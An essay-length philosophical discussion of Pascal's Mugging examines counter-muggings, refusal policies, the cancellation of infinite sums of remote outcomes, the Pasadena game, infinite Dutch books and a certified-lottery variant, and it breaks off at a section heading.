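An anonymous LessWrong post describes a hypothetical world in which every intelligent being gives in to Pascal's Mugging. The mugger demands that his victim work only for his goals from then on, not just hand over five dollars, and threatens a loss of 3↑↑↑↑3 units of utility. Anyone can make this threat at any time, so the best strategy on meeting another agent is to mug it first. If both finish speaking at the same moment, the one who named the larger number wins. Agents would therefore learn the most compact notation they could for large numbers, and might threaten a loss given by the Busy Beaver function, which outgrows every function a computer can calculate.

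Muggers wouldn't have to meet their victims, since someone with a powerful radio transmitter could mug every civilisation able to decode the message. The post suggests that a mugger could build a self-replicating robot too stupid to understand a mugging, send it into space to broadcast threats, and then commit suicide to avoid being mugged in return. The muggings might continue until everyone had been mugged, or until a single "Pascal Highlander" escaped and his goals took over.

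If anything, the story is too orderly in assuming that the agent who finishes first wins. A victim that gave in because of one huge number should change masters when it hears a larger one, as long as it still calculates in the same way. The Highlander could therefore keep his servants only by making sure that nobody else spoke to them.

The author thought that an AI couldn't be friendly to humanity if it foresaw all this and still considered giving in the lesser evil. The author also thought that a special rule against muggers would be a "bandaid" over a deeper fault. One reader thought the post made a decent case against appeasing muggers but didn't address the general problem that utilities can grow faster than probabilities shrink. The reader's objection seems right. A world full of agents that give in would be terrible, but a single agent deciding whether to pay five dollars doesn't choose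 how everyone else behaves. It could use the story as a reason to refuse only if it could show that refusing makes such a world less likely.

### A policy of refusing

The most promising game-theoretic answer is for the agent to choose a policy in advance and become known for refusing. A reputation for paying would attract impostors, and the more impostors know that the threat works, the weaker the threat is as evidence that the speaker has any powers.

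Against muggers who want money and know the agent's reputation, the policy works the same way as a well-known counter-pledge, but it does not require anyone to threaten a second massacre.

An unbounded maximiser, though, should still adopt a policy of refusing only if it has a higher expected value than paying. Suppose a reputation for paying would attract a thousand muggers a day for fifty years. Refusing would avoid about 18 million payments, totalling 91 million dollars, or the equivalent of about 18,000 lives. But suppose there is also a one in a trillion chance that a mugger will turn up who hasn't heard of the agent's reputation or doesn't care about it, and whose threat puts 10²⁰ expected lives at stake. Refusing then loses 10⁸ expected lives, so the agent should plan to pay.

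This could reverse if some of the muggers attracted by easy money would kill people even after receiving it. If each of the 18 million added a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a massacre that wouldn't otherwise have happened, a reputation for paying would lead to about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ expected deaths. The agent should then refuse, but only because refusing has the better expected outcome. It has never met these muggers, and a different guess about their motives could make it pay again.

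At least two commenters on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* accepted this consequence. One thought that giving in was perhaps correct, however absurd it seemed, if the calculation still favoured it after counting the disadvantages of being easy to exploit. Another agreed, provided that an unbiased and trustworthy AI had done the calculation, because 3↑↑↑↑3 people are "too many to get wrong".

An agent may also choose a policy of refusing muggers and then fail to keep to it. Once a mugger has made his threat, the policy has already failed to deter him. If the agent can pay him in secret, it can avoid an expected loss of 10²⁰ lives for five dollars without attracting anyone else. An agent that judges each act separately will therefore pay, even if it would have preferred to be the kind of agent that refuses. A commenter who defended the policy compared this to a hitchhiker stranded in a desert,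 who meets a driver who can tell whether he will repay him later and will help only if he will. The hitchhiker does better if he has a settled policy of repaying than if he waits until he reaches town to decide. The commenter believed, but did not claim to have proved, that an agent that took proper account of this would refuse the mugger as it would any other blackmailer.

An AI might be able to bind itself more firmly than a person can. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A mugger who claims to control an infinitely large universe threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine gives him resources. Even a 10⁻¹² probability that the threat is real might be enough to make the machine comply. To protect itself, it might change its utility function so that giving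 in would no longer maximise its utility.

However, the machine would have to decide whether to make this change while it still had its old goal. Judged by that goal, the change is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more paperclips by deterring muggers than it loses to muggers who aren't deterred. Muggers would also have to know about the change for it to deter them. And if machines can bind themselves to refuse, muggers may be able to bind themselves to punish refusers even when doing so harms their own interests. The machine would then again have to judge which side's commitment is more believable.

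## Does adding up every possible mugger give an answer?

Muggers and rivals can keep outbidding each other without end, but the agent doesn't have to wait for their offers. It could consider every possible mugger and rival at once, including those whose numbers would take too long to say, and work out whether paying or refusing has the higher expected value. Hiller and Hasan's pairing of outcomes suggests this approach because it compares everything that might follow from paying with everything that might follow from refusing. The comparison is simple if both expected values are finite, but they may not be if the stakes have no upper limit.

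### One sum with several answers

Suppose that for every whole number k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent gives a probability of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ to a being who will save 4ᵏ lives if the agent pays, and the same probability to a being who will save 4ᵏ lives if the agent refuses. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent is certain that one of the beings exists. That is unrealistic, but the expected number of lives saved is infinite for both paying and refusing, and dividing every probability by 10²⁰ wouldn't make either total finite.

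Each being's term in the sum is the number of lives multiplied by the probability, positive if the being favours paying and negative if it favours refusing.

| k | Probability of each being | Lives at stake | Mugger's term | Mirror image's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 16 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 64 | +4 | −4 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 256 | +8 | −8 |

If the agent pairs each mugger with his own mirror image, it gets

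(1 − 1) + (2 − 2) + (4 − 4) + (8 − 8) + … = 0

and the five dollars decide the matter. But it could also pair each mugger with the *previous* mirror image:

1 + (2 − 1) + (4 − 2) + (8 − 4) + … = 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + …

This total grows without limit, so the agent should pay any price. Pairing each mirror image with the previous mugger instead gives −1 − 1 − 2 − 4 and so on, which falls without limit and so favours refusing.

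The second pairing uses every mugger and every mirror image exactly once, just as the first does. In a finite list, it would leave one mirror image over. With four muggers and four mirror images, for example, the pairs add up to 8, and the leftover −8 brings the total back to zero. An infinite list has no last mirror image, so none is left over.

Zero isn't the default answer either. If the agent adds the terms one at a time in the order +1, −1, +2, −2, +4, −4, and so on, the running total goes 1, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0 and never settles. The agent gets zero only by counting every second total. In the order +1, +2, −1, +4, −2, +8, −4, and so on, the total goes 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 12, 8 and grows without limit, even without brackets.

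Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, give the usual test for whether a gamble has an expected value. One multiplies the size of each payoff, ignoring minus signs, by its probability and adds up the results. If the total is finite, the gamble has an expected value, which doesn't depend on the order of addition. They note that one could also allow an infinite expected value if only the gains, or only the losses, add up to infinity. Here both do, so the expected advantage of paying is undefined. If it were zero, subtracting the five dollars would give the agent a reason to keep its money, but subtracting five dollars from an undefined quantity leaves it undefined.

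A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* made the same point with much bigger numbers. They supposed that nobody had been mugged and that the agent was equally likely to save or kill 3↑↑↑3 people, 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and so on. They treated all the probabilities as equal because probabilities hardly affect sums this large. The total came to zero, plus infinity or minus infinity, or failed to converge, depending on the order in which the terms were added. The commenter added that an infinitely long universe at least puts its events in some order, "but what order are you even supposed to count expected utility in?" They saw no way out except a prior under which probability falls faster than Occam's razor would suggest as the stakes rise, and they disliked that too.

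The probability of a threat would have to fall steeply as its size grows. Under a prior that makes a threat of any size worth one expected life, a mugger gains nothing by threatening more lives. But an agent that counts threats of every size, along with their mirror images, still has to add +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on forever. Pairing each threat with its own mirror image gives a total of zero. Counting five threats first, then pairing the sixth threat with the first mirror image, the seventh with the second, and so on, gives a total of five lives. Similar reorderings can give any other whole number.

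### How general is the problem?

De Blanc's theorem shows that the problem extends well beyond these examples, which use convenient numbers. It covers any agent that gives every computable hypothesis fitting its observations a probability no lower than some positive, computable floor. In his 2007 proof, de Blanc treats the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. Its probabilities needn't be computable, and neither need its utility function, as long as the absolute value of the utility is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

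For each program that gives an output for the new input, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that reproduces all the agent's past results, so the agent's experience can't rule it out. For the new input, the hypothesis returns a result whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large in size as the program's output. Infinitely many terms in the series for the new input's expected utility have an absolute value of at least 1, so the series can't converge, because a series converges only if its terms shrink towards zero.

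The theorem doesn't involve threats or mirror images, and it doesn't show that the gains and losses are both infinite. De Blanc's 2009 paper on agents that act repeatedly distinguishes two cases. If utility is unbounded only above, in a way a computer can verify, the expected utility of any policy is either plus infinity or undefined. If utility is unbounded below as well, as it is for an agent that can imagine ever greater rescues and ever greater massacres, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

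De Blanc questions one of his proof's assumptions, that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares this to caring about one's perception of one's family and friends instead of caring about them. The assumption matters for Yudkowsky's case, in which the mugger threatens to kill people his victim will never see. The proof fits Bostrom's Pascal better, since he would live through his happy days himself. De Blanc says that for an agent that cares about unseen people, convergence would depend on its utility function, though he thinks his argument may extend to some of these cases.

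An undefined total is a problem for the mugger too, because he claims that expected utility theory requires the agent to pay, and it can't require either act if it gives neither a value. It also affects the agent's other decisions. De Blanc concludes that such an agent has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility", and that includes policies about mosquito nets and asteroids. Hiller and Hasan promised to leave classical decision theory as it was, but if the sum has no value, that theory gives Pascal no reason to step back when the mugger may be about to hit him.

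### The Pasadena game

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in a gamble with no mugger in it. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the stake is 2ⁿ/n dollars. The player receives this amount if n is odd and pays it if n is even. So heads on the first toss wins 2 dollars, heads on the second loses 2, and heads on the third wins about 2.67. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the weighted terms are

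1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms come to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69 cents. The total is about 35 cents if the player takes two negative terms after each positive one, and about $1.04 if the player takes two positive terms before each negative one. Reordering the terms can produce any total, including plus or minus infinity.

The coin tosses suggest an order, since the first comes before the second. Baker (2007) argues in *Putting Expectations in Order* that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order. Nover and Hájek think that no order is privileged, and Sprenger and Heesen find their case convincing. Merely possible muggers don't suggest an order as the tosses do, because nobody meets them one after another.

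In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran proposes valuing such games by their average payoff over many plays. A game's weak expectation is the number that this average is very likely to be close to after enough plays. More exactly, for any margin around that number, however narrow, the chance that the average falls outside it shrinks towards zero as the number of plays grows. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of 69 cents. If a game has an ordinary expected value, its weak expectation is the same number.

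The words "very likely" matter here because, as Sprenger and Heesen point out, the average never settles down permanently. If play continues for ever, the average will, with probability one, reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values again and again. Easwaran's rule therefore asks the player to neglect outcomes of very small probability. But neglecting only the worst of them leaves a game of infinite value, and neglecting only the best leaves one that is infinitely bad. Neglecting both evenly would give a sensible answer, but Sprenger and Heesen object that this assumes a privileged way of neglecting outcomes, which the rule was supposed to justify. Hiller and Hasan couldn't accept such a rule in any case, since they insist that Pascal must not ignore small probabilities just because they are small.

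Easwaran grants that weak expectations don't assign a value to every game, and they assign none to the one with the muggers and their mirror images. In a thousand rounds of that game, the agent should expect about one outcome of at least 4¹¹, or roughly four million lives, saved or lost. That outcome alone moves the average by about four thousand. In a million rounds, the largest outcome typically moves the average by about four million. The average swings more widely the longer the agent plays, even though the game is symmetrical around zero.

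The agent also faces its choice only once. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

### Good bets that add up to a loss

An agent who relies on cancellation checks that one possible mugger balances his opposite, then checks the next pair, and concludes that they all balance. Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) gives a reason to distrust that last step. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. In the version in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the gambler values every dollar equally.

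| Bet | Tails first on toss 1 | Tails first on toss 2 | Tails first on toss 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | | | +$1.50 |
| 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | +$0.25 |
| 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | +$0.125 |
| 4 | | | −$22 | +$0.0625 |

The bets continue in the same way, so the fourth also wins 45 dollars if tails first comes on toss 4. (The first bet loses a dollar if tails never comes, which has a probability of zero.) Every bet is worth taking. But a gambler who takes them all loses a dollar whatever happens, because whichever bet wins, the next bet loses a dollar more than that one wins. The same infinite table of wins and losses therefore gives a gain of two dollars if we add up the expected values of the bets, and a loss of one dollar if we add up what happens on each toss.

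Krishnaswami cited McGee's result in the 2007 thread as a reason to give up unbounded utility, which is the conclusion McGee drew. Yudkowsky disagreed in *Trust in Bayes*. He wrote that for any finite N, an agent should take the first N bets and can expect to profit. But the payoff from taking infinitely many bets isn't the limit of the payoffs from taking the first N, so he saw no reason why the agent's decision about infinitely many bets should be the limit of its decisions about the first N. He compared the case to an offer of as many dollars as one names, where every answer is worse than some other. Krishnaswami replied that Yudkowsky was now defending an agent that accepts Dutch books and doesn't choose by expected utility.

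Arntzenius and colleagues side with unbounded utility, arguing that Dutch books have no force when the number of bets is infinite, and that an agent may reasonably judge each bet favourable without being committed to taking them all. This may well show that the gambler is rational, but it doesn't help cancellation, because if bets that are each favourable need not be favourable together, pairs that each balance need not balance as a whole.

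### Could symmetry pick out one pairing?

The usual axioms of decision theory don't forbid the answer zero. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report Terrence Fine's proof that the axioms are consistent with *any* finite value for the Pasadena game. They are even consistent with ranking it above the Altadena game, which pays a dollar more on every outcome. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane cite a theorem that a gamble unbounded in both directions always has some coherent price, though coherence generally leaves an interval of prices open. *Perplexing expectations* suggests that further axioms might settle what the Pasadena game is worth, so a defender of cancellation could propose one that favours mirror images.

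It would be reasonable to require an agent to be indifferent between two acts that offer the same chances of the same outcomes. In the example, paying offers a 1/4 chance of saving 4 lives, a 1/8 chance of saving 16, and so on. Refusing offers the same chances of saving the same numbers, and the agent also keeps five dollars. The agent should therefore refuse, and it can see this without adding anything up. The defender can now also fault the rival pairing for comparing the payer's 1/8 chance of saving 16 lives with the refuser's 1/4 chance of saving 4, when the refuser also has a 1/8 chance of saving 16.

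This is a good argument, and it shows that an undefined sum need not leave the agent helpless. But it works only if the chances match at every one of infinitely many sizes. The defender would have to justify that match by something the agent knows, or by a principle it would accept in other cases, not by the convenience of the answer. Adding the terms in order of size doesn't work. Once the agent includes the five-dollar cost of paying, each mugger's offer is worth slightly less than 4ᵏ lives and his mirror image's slightly more, so the mugger comes first in every pair. The running total then swings between roughly zero and ever larger numbers.

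Before anyone has spoken, ignorance might justify treating each mugger and its mirror image as equally likely. But if each mirror image took one more binary digit to describe than its mugger, the Solomonoff prior would make it half as likely. The privileged pairing would then give 1/2 + 1 + 2 + 4 and so on, an infinite expected gain from paying. Even a mismatch that shrinks quickly can favor paying. If the kth mirror image is less likely than its mugger by only one part in 4ᵏ, the total is half a life, which is still worth 500 times the five dollars.

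After a mugger has spoken, his own pair no longer matches unless his words provide no evidence. Paying then offers a better chance of at least one enormous outcome than refusing does, so the principle about equal chances no longer applies. The defender could still insist on adding up the beings in mirror pairs. In the running example, the mugger's pair would come to 10²⁰ lives and every other pair to zero, so the agent should pay him under the privileged pairing.

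## Does a rival answer the original question or replace it?

Infinite lists of muggers are hard to add up, but two speakers whose threats match perfectly are not. An agent that hears both keeps its five dollars. The original puzzle, however, was about an agent that meets one man in an alley, and the standard objection to cancellation is that a second man gives the agent a different decision to make. The argument runs as follows:

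1. A decision theory has to give acceptable advice in the lone-mugger case, in which one stranger makes a threat and nobody else makes a threat or a pledge.
2. Expected utility theory, with unbounded utility and a p of 10⁻²⁰, recommends paying him, and that is not acceptable advice.
3. A rival's threat changes what the agent has heard and what it can expect to happen, so an agent facing both speakers has a different decision to make.
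4. Good advice about one decision doesn't correct bad advice about another.

If all four claims are true, the rival has not corrected the theory's mistake. Someone whose bathroom scales read ten kilos too high could get the right number by holding a balloon that lifts ten kilos, but the scales would still be wrong for the next person. Likewise, the agent's rule for two threats, pN − qM − c, does not change when the rival speaks. He only raises q from zero to 10⁻²⁰. If q goes back to zero, the rule again favours paying by 10²⁰ lives.

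The objection relies on a method that LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world* recommends for arguing honestly. Someone who disputes an idea assumes that every detail of the case favours the idea, then checks whether their objection still works. In a common example, a doctor has ten patients who each need a different organ, and could save them all by killing a healthy traveller for his organs. Someone who answers that the traveller's tissue wouldn't match is probably right about the biology, but hasn't said whether the doctor may kill him. The questioner therefore stipulates a perfect match and asks again.

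The method works just as well against the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. Suppose a completely reliable being tells an atheist that either there is no God or the Catholics are right about everything. The atheist can't appeal to rival gods any more and has to decide whether to convert.

A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* accused most of the post's suggestions of ignoring the least convenient possible world. One suggestion was that people need not care about simulated people who can never affect them. The commenter changed the threat to a loss of 3↑↑↑3 times the utility of five dollars to the victim, so it no longer mattered whom the victim cared about. A rival is even easier to remove, because the questioner can simply leave him out of the story.

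### Do only realistic cases matter?

A defender of cancellation could deny that a decision theory has to handle every imaginable case. An earlier wording of LessWrong's page allows this reply, advising that if the least convenient world is all but impossible, one should accept that the argument is valid and dispute whether it applies to the real world. The defender could then admit that expected utility theory would go wrong with a mugger who had no rival, but argue that nobody ever meets such a mugger.

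This is a bad defence of actual counter-muggings, because a lone mugger is far more realistic than a matched pair. Anyone can walk up to a stranger and make the threat, but getting a second person to make an equally believable opposite threat takes some arranging.

Counter-pledges have a similar timing problem. If a pledge on a blog is what makes refusing the mugger rational, then refusing was irrational before the pledge was posted, and it still is for people who haven't read it. It is hard to believe that someone who refused a mugger in 2007 was making a mistake, and that a later blog post made the same refusal rational for its readers.

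One LessWrong reader warned against drawing moral conclusions from fictional evidence, and another believed such thought experiments trained people to stop looking for creative solutions to real problems. They have a point if the aim is to protect someone's wallet, since a fix that works in most muggings would be good enough. But Yudkowsky introduced the mugging to test a decision rule. In *Pascal's Mugging* he stresses that an AI is its code and doesn't first check whether the code is reasonable, so it would apply the rule to whatever case came up. If the rule leads to the wrong choice when only the mugger speaks, it is partly luck that it leads to the right one when a rival speaks too, because the agent would have paid if the rival had stammered and seemed a little less convincing.

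### Were the rivals there all along?

When the rival actually speaks, a defender can't plausibly deny that the decision has changed. The agent has heard something new, and its best option now carries an expected loss of 10²⁰ lives instead of a thousandth of a life. Two decisions can't be the same if their best options differ this much.

Merely possible muggers are different because nobody adds them to the story. If some unseen being might reward people who refuse, that was possible before anyone mentioned it. When Hiller and Hasan make Pascal count what might happen if he declines, they are correcting the calculation for the original case, which left those possibilities out.

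The commenter Kindly, who had raised the problem of hypotheses without muggers, made a related point in the discussion of *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*. Everyone there could presumably already assign some probability to Kindly torturing a vast number of people. Kindly asked whether that probability would change significantly after a few "cheap and familiar statements" threatening to do so unless somebody paid five dollars.

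The standard objection therefore applies fully to actual counter-muggings and pledges, but it doesn't automatically defeat the many-muggers argument. That argument addresses the original question, though its answer is correct only if the remote rewards for paying and refusing are equal once a lone mugger has spoken.

The objector can also stipulate that the totals are unequal. In the least convenient world for Hiller and Hasan, the mugger has always kept his word, a reliable informant has ruled out any reward for refusing, and p is still only 10⁻²⁰. The stranger in their paper concedes that Pascal should perhaps accept the offer if the totals differ, so Hiller and Hasan would have to defend paying in this case.

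That is less embarrassing than it sounds, since paying a man in an alley seems foolish largely because he is so obviously a fraud, and the informant has removed some of the reasons for thinking so. A case with no mugger makes it easier to judge whether giving up something certain for a chance of 10⁻²⁰ is still foolish.

### Taking the mugger away

Much of people's reluctance to pay may come from their dislike of being cheated. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* suggested that the original story triggers "anti-cheating adaptations", an evolved resistance to exploitation by cleverer members of the tribe. The commenter didn't think this was a good reason to refuse if the stakes were real. On this view, someone who is willing to let ridiculous hypotheses control their actions whenever the stakes are large enough should also accept the mugging.

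Under Pentashagon's post, Kindly wrote that "the scariest version of Pascal's mugging is the mugger-less one," and in the other discussion told anyone vulnerable to the mugging that "you can mug yourself just fine without my help." Even before Kindly commented on Pentashagon's post, a reader could have hypothesized that sending Kindly five dollars by PayPal would save 3↑↑↑3 people from torture and get them candy instead. There may be infinitely many such hypotheses, and Kindly asked how anyone could show that the expected benefit was small enough to ignore in every case.

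As an example, a commenter there suggested that the existence of monotheistic religions is weak evidence for a god who eternally tortures people who steal from the cookie jar, so perhaps a benevolent AI should destroy all cookie jars. The commenter saw no reason to think that this particular hypothesis would control what the AI did, but thought that some similar hypothesis would.

Yudkowsky was surprised that Bostrom hadn't included this version in his article. Another reader, Paul Crowley, replied, "Ouch, this rules out game-theoretic solutions." A reputation for refusing, or a pledge to punish payers, works by discouraging people from making threats, and nobody has made a threat about the cookie jar. A rival could threaten to punish anyone who destroys a cookie jar, but he would need another threat for each new hypothesis.

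One participant in the discussion of *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* came close to seeing this limit. He reasoned that if a mugger could get five dollars out of him, the same mugger could get his house, a year of slavery or control of his mind for the rest of his life. He would refuse, because letting millions of people exploit him this way would be disastrous. But he made an exception for "Pascal's Incoming Meteor", because a meteor can't come back and ask for more. He thought it might be reasonable to give five dollars towards a system for deflecting it. His policy of refusing muggers doesn't help him decide which improbable meteors justify giving five dollars.

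The reader who thought the story of a world full of muggers left the general problem untouched complained more broadly that people kept trying to solve the mugging too specifically. This reader had privately thought of about half a dozen solutions and suspected that some worked for the mugger in the story, but none went further. A pledge against paying muggers is clearly a fix this narrow, since it applies only to payments to muggers.

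The mugger is still useful for stating the puzzle. As someone replied to Kindly, the mugger turns it into a choice between two acts, which people can discuss without first agreeing on a prior or a version of utilitarianism. But framing the puzzle around him also suggests solutions that depend on his presence.

### Mugged by the future

The mugger in Balfour's dialogue starts with an ordinary-looking swindle and then explains why his victim doesn't need him. He meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks him to buy a pint. He says a secret organisation is preparing a plague, and the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines. The vaccine plant needs another £2 to keep its electricity on, and no other pub sells the beer.

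Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that his pint will make the difference, which comes to one in a quadrillion. If humanity survives, about ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal then says there is a 99 per cent chance that humanity will die out early anyway. The mugger cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, which is 2,000 days at his 20,000 days to a life (the mugger says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

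The two probabilities wouldn't have to match nearly so closely here. If buying the pint means giving up about a thousandth of a life, a story in which buying it *causes* the extinction only has to be a little over 99 per cent as likely as the mugger's. Perhaps the organisation is making the plague in the brewery's laboratory. But nothing guarantees even this looser match, and people know enough about breweries and vaccines to have some reason to think one story more likely than the other.

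As Pascal turns to leave, the mugger tells him that from now on he will be mugged "by the future of humanity itself". The mugger asks him to imagine choosing between two shops. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, so taking it makes Pascal slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to secure a treaty that reduces the risk of nuclear war.

Pascal responds with a form of cancellation. He says the shop near the building uses a calming light blue in its branding, while the other shop uses a fierce orange. If he helps the blue shop stay in business, some future leader may shop there, feel calmer and avoid a rash decision. The mugger agrees that there are many more stories like this, but points out that being able to tell a catastrophic story about each act doesn't make the stories equally plausible. Pascal suggests treating the risks as equal anyway, because nobody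 could work out the difference. The mugger says this would be a mistake.

The mugger is right that the stories don't match, but he exaggerates how much they matter. After the allowance for early extinction, ten quadrillion lives count as about 10¹⁴. If the two trips differ in extinction risk by less than 10⁻¹⁷, a convenience worth five dollars should decide where Pascal shops. Suppose the chance of a serious crash is one in ten million, the chance that the other driver is a crucial envoy is one in a million, and the chance that losing him leads to extinction is one in a thousand. The risk is then 10⁻¹⁶, an expected loss of a hundredth of a life, or 50 dollars, and Pascal should use the less convenient shop. If crucial envoys are a hundred times rarer, the expected loss is 50 cents and he can use the more convenient one. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to say which estimate is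 right.

Hiller and Hasan believe at least some of Balfour's risks have symmetrical partners, but the envoy doesn't seem to have one. His natural counterpart would be an envoy on the road to the orange shop, but that road has no diplomatic building. The effect of orange packaging on world leaders is a separate risk that happens to count against the opposite choice, and its size doesn't depend on the number of envoys. Hiller and Hasan also deny that such far-reaching demands would be a reason to abandon expected utility theory, so they might accept that Pascal should sometimes take the longer road.

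### Every act has outlandish outcomes

Balfour's shopper worries about one planet, but some remote outcomes of his trip are much bigger. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum uses a chart to show what happens when an agent tries to count them. Each point on the chart is a possible outcome of an act, with better outcomes higher up and less likely ones further to the right.

The example is a $7,000 donation for malaria nets, which saves roughly one life. Further to the right on the chart are less probable outcomes, in which the nets kill somebody or save a child who goes on to cure cancer. These change the expected value only slightly, because their improbability outweighs their importance. Further still, the nets save a visitor from another dimension, who then rescues or kills an unimaginable number of people. Outcomes this far out are important enough to more than make up for their improbability,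 so the points spread out above and below the middle of the chart, in the shape of a funnel lying on its side.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show what the funnel does to the donation's expected value.

| Outcome added to the calculation | Probability | Lives | Expected value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nets prevent malaria | About 1 | +1 | 1 |
| A remote rescue | 10⁻²⁰ | +10³⁰ | About 10¹⁰ |
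| A more remote massacre | 10⁻³⁰ | −10⁵⁰ | About −10²⁰ |
| An even more remote rescue | 10⁻⁴⁰ | +10⁷⁰ | About 10³⁰ |

An agent that ignores every outcome less likely than 10⁻²⁵ will think the donation wonderful, but if it lowers that limit to 10⁻³⁵, it will think the donation catastrophic. The donation's effect on malaria makes no difference to either judgement. If the agent considers every outcome, the donation has no defined expected value. The same happens with the infinite lists of muggers, although here nobody has threatened or promised anything.

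The essay also replies to the mugger himself that the five dollars might do as much good elsewhere. A child saved from malaria might grow up to invent a way into other dimensions and save as many lives there as he talks about. This would take a long chain of unlikely events, as does the mugger's story. The same reply doesn't work against a serious effort to prevent human extinction, which is more likely to succeed than a child chosen at random. The reply may give a reason not to pay the mugger, but according to the essay a deeper problem remains, because expected utility theory would probably recommend something equally silly instead.

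One reader thought the funnel in the chart should slope upwards, because bed nets are more likely to please visitors from other dimensions than to annoy them. The author answered that the chart doesn't have to be symmetrical. Most new outcomes hardly affect the total, but occasionally one far outweighs all the earlier ones and may change the total's sign. The reader was surely right that the chart needn't balance, and this undermines the claim that remote outcomes cancel out. If kindness pleases the visitors even slightly more often than it offends them, the remote outcomes don't cancel, and they determine where the donation goes.

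### A lottery with known odds

In all these cases the agent is guessing at probabilities, so a defender of cancellation can always suggest that the agent has overlooked an offsetting possibility. A certified lottery removes the guesswork. A five-dollar ticket gives the agent a known 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives, about the same as the chance of a fair coin landing heads 66 times in a row.

The lottery ticket is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation and costs a thousandth of a life, so an expected utility maximiser buys it. These are the numbers from the running example, but the seller isn't threatening anyone and nobody has to take his word for the odds. No rival opposes the purchase. If one threatened to punish anyone who bought a ticket, he would be changing the lottery, just as a counter-mugger changes the mugging.

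The many-muggers argument supports buying the ticket. If all the unseen beings who might reward the purchase cancel out those who might reward keeping the money, the agent is left to weigh a ticket worth 10²⁰ lives against its price of five dollars. Hiller and Hasan discount a remote reward only if there is a matching reward for the opposite choice, and no reward for keeping the money matches the certified prize for ticket-holders.

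They do suggest a way to resist at the end of their dialogue, when Pascal is thinking about the St. Petersburg game. In this game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the player wins 2ⁿ rubles if n heads come first. The chance of exactly n heads is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each value of n adds half a ruble to the expected prize, and the total is infinite. Pascal has recently paid a million rubles to play and won four.

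The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whom Hiller and Hasan quote in a footnote, answers that anyone who offers this game is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. This answer is effective, because if the house could pay at most 2⁵⁰ rubles, about a quadrillion, the game would be worth only 26 rubles. But it doesn't affect a lottery with one fixed prize that the organisers are known to have.

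Pascal says that if he tossed fifty heads in a row, he would be more worried that he was crazy, or in a glitching simulation, than excited about his winnings. He wonders whether, beyond a certain point, he is just as likely to get the reward however the coins land. If something similar is true of the lottery, buying a ticket might not make the prize any more likely.

He is right to be worried. Suppose that before the toss he gives a probability of one in a trillion to a glitch that would make every coin land heads. If he sees 66 heads, a glitch becomes about 74 million times more likely than a fair coin. But he has to decide whether to buy the ticket before the toss, so his choice depends on every possible outcome. In the table, after a glitch he is as likely to get the prize without a ticket as with one, which is an assumption in his favour.

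| What might happen | Probability before the toss | Expected lives gained by buying |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins, all heads | About 10⁻²⁰ | About 10²⁰ |
| A glitch, all heads | 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| Fair coins, at least one tail | Nearly 1 | 0 |

The glitch adds a second way for the coins to come up all heads, but barely reduces the chance that fair coins do so. Buying therefore still gains about 10²⁰ lives. For the five dollars to matter, the prize would have to not depend on the ticket in all but one in 10²³ of the cases where fair coins land heads every time. A lottery that pays people who didn't buy tickets would be stranger than a long run of heads, and Pascal's doubts about his sanity give him no reason to believe in one.

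He also can't get a tie by distrusting the certificate. Suppose he is only 90 per cent sure that the lottery is genuine, and gives the other 10 per cent to a version that saves the 10⁴⁰ people only if he *doesn't* buy. The ticket is still worth an expected 8 × 10¹⁹ lives. The two versions would cancel only if he thought them equally likely, and then the certificate would give him no reason to favour either one.

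In philosophy, fanaticism means preferring a tiny enough chance of a large enough good to any guaranteed modest good. Hiller and Hasan could accept the fanatical answer, since they want to keep classical decision theory unchanged, and rules that forbid fanaticism have problems of their own. But the answer is hard to accept, because someone who bought a ticket every second for eighty years would spend about 12.6 billion dollars, enough to save 2.5 million lives at 5,000 dollars each, and would have about one chance in 40 billion of ever winning.

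## What do answers that change the decision rule do differently?

Nobody opposes the buyer of a certified lottery ticket, so an answer that covers both the lottery and the mugger has to change the calculation itself. The three most discussed changes are to cap how much any outcome is worth, to ignore small probabilities, and to adopt a prior on which hardly anybody ever controls the fate of vast numbers of people.

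The comparison below applies each change to the decision rule to the lone mugger, the mugger whose rival is half as believable, and the lottery. An agent with unbounded utility that makes none of these changes pays the mugger in both versions and buys the lottery ticket.

### A ceiling on value

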